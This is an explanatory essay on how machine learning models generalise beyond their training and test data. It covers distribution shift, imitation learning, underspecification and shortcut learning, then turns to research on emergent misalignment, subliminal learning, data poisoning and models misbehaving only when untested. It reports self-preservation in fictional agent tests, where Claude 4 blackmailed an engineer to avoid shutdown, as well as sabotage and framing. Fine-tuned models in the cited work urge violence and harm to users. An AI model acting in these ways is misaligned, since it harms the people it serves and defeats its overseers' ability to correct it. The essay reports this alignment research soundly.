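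*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. The system sorted users' requests by intent, and some requests were outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true new shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, precision was 86.7% and the system answered 68.7% of requests.

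Next they simulated a change in the right answers, turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot correct for this because the inputs haven't changed. With 5% of those answers changed, new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, at a coverage of 51.7%. With 10% changed, the procedure certified nothing. That is to be expected, since hardly any threshold can deliver 90% precision when one in ten of the most confident answers is wrong.

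They also tested a monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time. Such a change adds two or three errors to every hundred labelled answers. If the system already makes about seven errors per hundred, the count will often vary by that much by chance. Until the monitor detects the change, the system keeps giving answers under a certificate that is no longer valid.

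A medical study had more encouraging results. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks AI-written summaries of medical documents and shows the reviewer important sentences that the summary may have omitted. They set its thresholds to miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. They then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, using five datasets that included radiology reports, conversations with doctors and discharge summaries. The average miss rate stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

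Bedi and colleagues credit this to slack rather than to the guarantee, which doesn't cover such transfers. On the datasets they were set on, the thresholds missed only about 2% to 10% of omissions, which left room for the miss rate to rise. With this much slack, the system saved reviewers little reading on three of the datasets, where it showed them 62% to 72% of all the sentences in the source. The transfers were also milder in one respect than Priye and colleagues' harshest test. The documents changed, but the same AI model, following the same basic procedure, decided what counted as an omission in all five datasets.

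A second guarantee, which limited the chance that a summary contained an unsupported sentence the system had failed to flag, transferred less well. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge documents and applied it to long ones, the rate was 17.5%, above the 15% limit. Length alone can raise the rate, even if the error rate per sentence stays the same. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being an unflagged error, a summary of 10 sentences has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a summary of 30 has a 26% chance.

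### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A system can also cause the shift. If doctors learn which doses the pharmacy's software flags, they may start writing prescriptions differently. The effect is stronger when a system takes many steps in a row, because each action helps determine the next input.

Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions, is the best-studied case. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of skilled drivers. The drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If a small mistake brings the model closer to the edge than the drivers went, the model is more likely to make another.

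Let ε be the chance of a mistake on each step in familiar situations and T the number of steps. If the model could always carry on as though nothing had happened, it would make about εT mistakes. In the worst case it is completely lost after the first one. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most

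εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With one mistake per thousand steps, a drive of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps on average, instead of 0.1. A drive of 1,000 steps has about 370, instead of 1. A held-out test on the experts' recordings would show 99.9% accuracy in both cases. More recordings of skilled driving can lower ε, but they don't remove the square.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that collects the missing data. The developer trains a first model on the expert's recordings and lets it drive. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the model got into, and the developer adds these corrections to the dataset and retrains. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the model's own mistakes produce.

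Suppose the final model errs on a share ε of the steps along its own path, and each error would add at most u to the loss, compared with the right action, if the expert took over afterwards. The total extra loss is then at most uεT, which grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3, the drive of 1,000 steps loses about 3 steps instead of 370.

This requires an expert who can label any situation the model reaches, a model class that can fit the pooled data well, and enough rounds of correction to find a model that does well on its own path. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If one error can ruin the rest of the drive, u is about as large as T, and the cost is again on the order of εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method avoids this in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert along the way.

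DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. On a real road, an unfinished model can't safely make the mistakes that the expert is supposed to correct. The developer would need either a safety driver or a simulator. A safety driver who takes over early would cut short the situations the method is meant to record, and a simulator would again make training differ from deployment.

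## Models that test the same and behave differently

The pharmacy's deployment gap also depends on which model its developer happens to get, because models with the same held-out error can perform very differently on the new clinics' forms. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so each seed produces a different model from the same data. Underspecification means that many different models fit the data and pass the held-out test equally well.

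### One epidemic, two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average, so

dI/dt = βI·(S/N) − I/D

At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β or D separately. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days, the counts fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4.

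The two pairs lead to very different forecasts. Let R = βD, the number of people each early case infects. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R, and the share of the population infected at that moment is

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

The first pair has R = 3 and a peak of 30%, and the second has R = 1.8 and a peak of 12%. A hospital planner would want to know which is right, but more accurate counts from the same weeks would not help. Later counts would help once enough people had caught the disease to slow its spread, but the planner should have arranged the beds before then.

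In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on which value of D the fitting program happened to start from. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to narrow down D.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

The paper, from 2020, then looked for the same problem in the neural networks of the time. Its researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on some 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They gave all 80 models several stress tests, each designed to probe a behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover. Some used severely distorted copies of the ImageNet pictures. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average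 accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between models.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 models scored almost the same on the held-out test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated pictures the spread was more than twenty times as large. A model's held-out score was a poor predictor of its score on those pictures, and doing well on one kind of distortion was a poor predictor of doing well on another.

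Still, most of the loss in accuracy was common to all the models. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and the best of 50 seeds would probably have recovered only five or six of them. Switching to BiT recovered 36, so a better model and more data mattered far more than the seed for distorted photographs.

The seed mattered more in other experiments. The researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT and fine-tuned them to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores all correlated with people's judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly each version associated professions with men or women and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An employer who used such a model to match CVs to jobs could get a strongly or a mildly stereotyped one, and couldn't tell which from the test scores.

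Simple models can be underspecified too. A genetic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a developer usually sorts them into clusters and uses one variant from each. In one study, researchers used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 scores that differed in these choices. All of them did about equally well on other British people, but their accuracy on people of other backgrounds varied much more. The rank correlation between a score's accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. A score in the more accurate half for British people had roughly a 55% chance of being in the more accurate half for people of other backgrounds.

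### Misleading data and ambiguous data

Suppose that doctors at the clinics that supplied the pharmacy's scans always write dangerously high doses in red ink and safe ones in black. A model trained on these scans can then get a perfect score either by comparing the dose with the limit or by looking at the colour of the ink. The colour rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data but is not the one the developer intended. Learning such a rule is called shortcut learning. Treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, in the inference datasets described earlier, was another shortcut.

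In these cases, the data are ambiguous. A good model exists, but a bad one would pass the test too, and the random seed used in training may determine which one the developer gets.

Now suppose doctors use red ink for patients with failing kidneys, and nothing else on the scan mentions the kidneys. The ink then carries information about danger that the model can't get elsewhere, so any model with the best possible score has to use it. These data are misleading for a pharmacy whose doctors don't follow the custom. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and mention a real skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles.

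Misleading data and ambiguous data need different remedies. When the ink is misleading, more scans from the same clinics would make a model rely on it more firmly, so the developer has to remove the ink or add the kidney data. When the data is ambiguous, a few scans that separate the two rules, such as a safe dose in red, could be enough. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired. Ten million more red and black scans of the same kind would not narrow that gap.

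Retraining with several seeds can help distinguish ambiguous data from misleading data. If the runs fail in different ways, the data are ambiguous. If they all fail in the same way, the data may be misleading, or training may produce the same shortcut every time. Ink colour is easier to learn than arithmetic, for example, so models trained with fifty different seeds might well all rely on colour.

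### Whether scale settles the question

Models that learned the true probabilities of every next word would all make identical predictions, whatever their random seeds, so we might expect models to become more alike as developers make them larger and train them longer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, using models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. They measured the difference between two models' predictions, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the predictions are the same.

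At first, the models all gave every word about the same probability. Their predictions moved closer together as they learned how common each word is, then sharply apart as they began to use context, even though every model was still improving. This can happen if, for example, one model learns about medicine first and another about geography.

In the last phase the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest never really did. The models ended up with stable predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". Their predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives were less stable than for grammatical words, and on rare words they finished further apart than they had started. This suggests that scale helps, but least with the rare drug names on which the pharmacy's model is already weak. The largest model in the study was very small by current standards, so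 the disagreement on rare words may shrink further in larger ones.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a more recent system, a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters, on 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks. They trained six versions, each with a different random seed, and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from the public, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The version with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose by the held-out test would have released the version that was worst for most other speakers.

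All six versions started from the same weights, so the seed affected only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the order of the recordings. Most of the spread persisted with dropout turned off, so the order of the recordings was probably the main cause, though some randomness in the hardware remained.

The spread also affected measurements of fairness. In another dataset, the system made the most errors for Black speakers, and its error rate for them varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Someone comparing two systems using one run of each could easily conclude that one design is fairer when it only had a luckier seed.

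Scale reduced the problem here too. A version with 8 billion parameters had a spread of 2.66 points on Common Voice, but that was over three seeds, which tend to show a smaller range than six. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed affected fairness less on most measures. But increasing the same kind of clean data from 100 to 460 hours raised the spread in the main fairness measure by 37%. Variety may therefore matter more than volume, although the study's direct comparison of the two was inconclusive.

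Seeds don't affect every behaviour equally. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to write their reasoning in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a larger difference than any change to the data or training method had made. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect reliably. Yet all three versions reasoned in Greek, which the original models never did, because the training examples repeatedly demonstrated that behaviour. The runs were much less consistent about when to call a statement true and when to call it unproven, and most of the weakest run's losses were on logic questions.

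### Green, grue and the limits of data

There is a more general argument that no dataset, however large, determines what a model will do on inputs it hasn't seen. It goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

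Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler idea than "grue" depends on the language. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue first and green later. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to mention the date to define "green", and would find our hypothesis the complicated one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects the puzzle to neural networks, says Goodman concluded rather gloomily that people favour "green" only because the word is entrenched in their habits of classifying and explaining.

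The twenty driving conditions in an earlier example can be combined in 1,048,576 ways. If a developer labels all but ten of these combinations yes or no, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules still fit every label. For each of the ten unlabeled combinations, exactly half of those rules output yes.

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) applies this argument to language models. Everything anyone could observe before 2026 fits both a rule of always being honest with people and a rule of being honest only until the first moment of 2026, when the model would take control and start lying. Arvan concludes that no test or inspection of a model's internals can establish which rule it has learned, and that aligning language models with human values is therefore impossible. The date has since passed, but a version of the second rule with a later date fits everything seen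 since.

This is right as a claim about proof, but it applies equally to aspirin, bridges and other people. Nobody can prove that aspirin won't become poisonous tomorrow, yet people predict its effects well enough to take it. Arvan's own remedy, policing and deterring AI systems as societies do with people, also depends on predicting from past behaviour how the systems will respond.

Predictability requires a probability, and here the argument from fitting rules has a gap. Suppose rules f and g both fit all the data perfectly. By Bayes' theorem,

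P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

The data do not change the odds between f and g. Those odds come from inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some rules more often than others. If training is a million times more likely to produce a truthful model than one that stops being truthful on a particular date, it remains a million times more likely after both have passed every test. This ratio cannot be inferred from the number of bad rules that exist.

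*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives an example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has hundreds of millions of digits, and nearly all of these functions get almost everything else wrong. Based on that count alone, one would expect the network to fail, yet it learned to add. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that get nearly every training example right and do no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training hardly ever produces such networks.

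Language models also have biases of this kind. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes them as soft preferences that enough data can override. It cites a 2024 experiment in which models learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" variants researchers had constructed from it.

These replies work well against grue but less well against red ink, because a bias towards rules that are easy to learn may favour the shortcut. The essay on counting arguments goes too far when it says that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising the way humans want, since its evidence is mostly about new cases that resemble the training cases. In the speech study, six attempts with the same recipe produced both good and bad versions, so both were likely outcomes.

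A model that misbehaves only when nobody is testing it falls somewhere in between. A rule that changes a model's behaviour on an arbitrary date seems very improbable, but Arvan points out that models sometimes recognise a test from its input. How likely a model is to learn to misbehave only outside tests depends on the training method, and developers need experiments to find out. If a developer trains 50 models independently and all of them pass a stress test, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such runs would fail it. This prediction is useful, but it covers only what the test measures.

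### Stress tests and ensembles

A developer can narrow the choice between models by testing more than average accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first scores each group of cases separately, such as prescriptions from each clinic. The second uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as scans from a new machine. The third changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. For example, a pharmacy could recolour a red prescription black and check whether the software still flags it.

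This would expose the ink shortcut, but only if someone had thought to check for ink. A model that performs well on pixelated images may still perform badly on blurred ones, so the developer needs a separate test for each behaviour that matters.

Another option is to keep several models and compare their answers. Averaging their predictions removes some of the errors that depend on the seed, and disagreement between them suggests that an input may be unfamiliar. In the 2020 experiments, two ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, but only about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

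Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Two ResNet-50 models agreed on 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, but each was right on only 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. The minimum is almost the same for the BiT models, even though they were right twice as often. When a shared shortcut leads models to the same wrong answer, they will outvote the correct one, as annotators do when they misread the same abbreviation.

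Teney and colleagues therefore deliberately train models that differ. For each example, they calculate how much a small change to each part of the input would change each model's answer, and they penalise two models for being sensitive to the same changes. If one model relies on the ink, this pushes the next to use something else. Another penalty keeps the models from differing only in how they respond to patterns that no real image contains. On questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

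This shows a developer some of the rules that fit the data, but choosing one still takes an expert's judgement or a few examples from the new setting. Teney and colleagues stress that a developer can't use the held-out score to choose between models that all do well on it.

### Varied environments and other training objectives

Scans from several environments can sometimes be enough to choose between the rules without an expert. If one clinic uses red ink for high doses, another uses it for repeat prescriptions and a third never uses it, the colour rule fails on some of the training data and the dose rule doesn't. This works only if the shortcut varies between environments, so adding more clinics with the same ink custom doesn't help.

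Developers can also change what they train the model to do. A standard classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. Once it has learned that red means dangerous, it already classifies nearly every training example with confidence, so the loss is close to zero and further training changes little. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which means learning what dangerous prescriptions look like and what safe ones look like. To classify a scan, it works out how probable that scan would be under each label and applies Bayes' theorem:

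p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y)·p(y)

Because it has to predict the whole scan, it can't stop at the ink and must learn about the doses too.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two approaches on five established tests. The "hard cases" in the table are the group on which a model is least accurate, data from a new source, or both. For example, CelebA contains very few blond men, so models that look for blond hair tend to use gender as a clue. The last column gives the best result from three existing methods for avoiding shortcuts. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

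| Test | Familiar data: standard | Familiar data: generative | Hard cases: standard | Hard cases: generative | Hard cases: best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 | 32.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 78.3 |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 31.8 |
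| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 58.1 |

The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases in all five tests, without any information about which shortcuts to avoid. Their result on Waterbirds was strong, but on CelebA a simple rebalancing of the data did almost as well, and on CivilComments the gain came with more than twice as many errors on familiar data. The generative image models were also much larger than the standard ones, but making the standard ones larger didn't help. On CivilComments, when the two models had the same design and size, the generative one still did better on the worst-served group, by 61.4% to 35.7%.

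Changing the objective changes the inductive bias, and no bias suits every problem. In a simplified setting with artificial data, Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers rely most on the features that agree with the label most consistently. This worked well when the intended feature was very reliable, but when they made it noisier, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both familiar and hard cases. If ink and dose always coincide in the training data, they agree with the label equally often, so this bias can't separate them. Generative classifiers also take a lot of computation to run, because they have to assess the whole input once for every possible label. For images this takes many passes through the network, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation currently needed impractically high.

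## How training on examples of good conduct generalises

A chatbot can write anything, while a classifier chooses among a few labels, so far more rules fit the chatbot's training examples. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web, including medical textbooks, angry forum posts and crime novels about murderous pharmacists, and can write like any of them. The chain then fine-tunes the model into an assistant by training it further on a comparatively small set of example conversations, people's ratings and written principles. Anthropic, for example, uses a 20,000-word constitution of principles for its model Claude in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

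No set of training examples covers every question. Suppose one example shows a chatbot declining to help a patient double a dose. This example fits both the rule "decline whenever a dose is unsafe" and the rule "protect the patient's health". If a patient has already taken a double dose and asks what to do, a chatbot that learned the first rule might decline, while one that learned the second would explain how to get help.

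The rule a model learns depends partly on what it could already do. In describing its "persona selection model", Anthropic argues that chatbots behave in human-like ways largely by default. On this view, a model learns from web text to write many characters, and fine-tuning mostly selects one of them to be the assistant. An example of conduct then both trains the model on what to do in one case and shifts it towards the kind of character who would do that.

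### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case of the second effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model recommended that users electrocute themselves, proposed violence to people who needed money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. When training on a narrow task leads to misconduct on unrelated ones, it is called emergent misalignment.

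Training on secure code had no such effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. The responses were just as insecure, but the purpose made it reasonable to write them.

A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have had little chance of predicting this, even after finding every security flaw, because no example mentions electrocution or the fate of humanity. A reviewer who looked only at the code would judge both datasets the same, although only one of them is dangerous.

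Weak evidence can also add up across a dataset. Suppose each example is just 1% more likely to come from a malicious assistant than from a decent one. A single example then hardly changes the odds, but 6,000 independent ones multiply them by

1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁶

which would overwhelm almost any initial presumption of decency. Training a neural network isn't the same as applying Bayes' theorem, and the examples in a real dataset aren't independent, so the number itself means little. But it shows how 6,000 examples could each pass inspection and still push a model a long way in one direction.

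Some harmful datasets look innocent when each example is read on its own. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced misalignment by training models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, scatological answers, or facts that together point to a particular person. In the dataset of aesthetic preferences, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos.

### How common the effect is

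*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training on wrong advice in each field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct advice didn't. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a reviewer who removed only the obvious errors would have left the more harmful ones in the data.

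These datasets were synthetic, and most were wrong throughout. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Ordinary mistakes in a dataset are therefore probably less dangerous than the headline experiments suggest.

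Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets each and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately. If r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did afterwards, the shift is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A model that deceived people in 50% of cases before training and 65% after has a shift of 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 but produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, which are the best-known test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change.

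The results for Ministral and Qwen, the two extremes, need some caution. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen may have changed so little because its unusual design means that LoRA, the fine-tuning method the researchers used, bypasses much of the network. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The researchers also trained each combination only once, although results can vary with the random seed.

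It isn't clear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. Owain Evans, whose group discovered it, told Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, and the two newest models in their study were the least affected.

The effect also seems fairly easy to suppress, at least on the surface. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when its researchers included ordinary chat data in training, only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully reversed the misalignment from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an equally quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, its researchers could make the same model misaligned, realign it, and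 make it misaligned again. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others showing that some remedies only hide the misconduct, which returns when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. A developer who adds some benign conversations and reruns the usual test could easily conclude too early that the misalignment is gone.

### Villains or distance

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and compared these features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", had become more active in every misaligned model. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in the misaligned versions, those models misbehaved less. References to a "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning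 of some misaligned models.

The character seems to come from the web text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and the results were full of villains, domination and harmful agency.

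Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer in an evil way and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of models and datasets. This pattern did not appear when they only instructed a model to play an evil character.

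The result from Li, Dai and colleagues makes emergent misalignment look more like ordinary generalisation, which is strongest near the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict which prompts would produce misaligned answers afterwards. The correlation that Li, Dai and colleagues found probably overstates how well anyone could forecast a single answer, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that worked best.

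Both explanations could be partly right, since distance may determine where a model misbehaves and the available characters may determine how. But the models seem unlikely to all share a single evil character. When Li, Dai and colleagues extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

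### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, whereas emergent misalignment starts from data with something odd about them. In another experiment from 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only responses that were plain lists of numbers in the right format. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called this subliminal learning. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment this way, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

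The student generally had to start from the same model as the teacher. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's special training moves its parameters by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in each parameter. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to imitate the teacher reduces the squared difference, and a small step of size η changes the student's parameters by

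ηJᵀJd

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher's outputs on the number sequences have changed at all, the step moves the student towards the teacher, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because its J is then different too.

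Filtering the data for references to owls, or for malice, will therefore find nothing. Recording which model wrote the data and how that model behaves would be more useful. The practical danger is still uncertain. Researchers have reproduced the effect in several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA. The paper also points out that OpenAI, whose models showed the effect most reliably, doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

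Training data can also be corrupted deliberately, and a larger dataset may not dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that roughly the same small number of corrupted documents could affect models regardless of dataset size.

### Teaching Claude why

If training on a narrow set of bad examples can worsen a model's behaviour in general, a similarly narrow set of good examples might improve it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which addressed a known fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the model worked as an agent with access to a company's email and could protect itself or its goal by acting unethically. It sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing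 someone for a crime.

The researchers think the safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Faced with a dramatic story about an AI, Claude apparently followed the pattern of such stories in the web text. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, and in every example the assistant did the right thing. They then tried versions in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons. Finally, they used conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

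| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the first dataset were all correct and closely resembled the test, yet training on them removed only a third of the misbehaviour. The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large, even though none of it showed an AI acting in a dilemma of its own. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like cases can reduce misbehaviour on the test without improving conduct elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice.

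After drafting each response for the advice data, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

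### Changing what the model has read

The same researchers also tried to change Claude's expectations of how AIs behave. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs act admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. The stories emphasised psychological health, for example through characters who set boundaries and manage self-criticism, but any stories about kind AIs might work.

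*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) made a similar comparison during pretraining, when a model first learns from web text. The study compared four models: one trained on unfiltered text, one on text without discussions of AI, one with extra documents about AIs behaving badly, and one with extra documents about AIs behaving well. The extra documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and later fine-tuning weakened the effect without removing it. This suggests that adding good examples during pretraining can be worthwhile. Filtering out every bad example would be difficult because the villains that Vetter and colleagues traced appear in so much human writing, and a model that had never encountered manipulation might be worse at recognising it.

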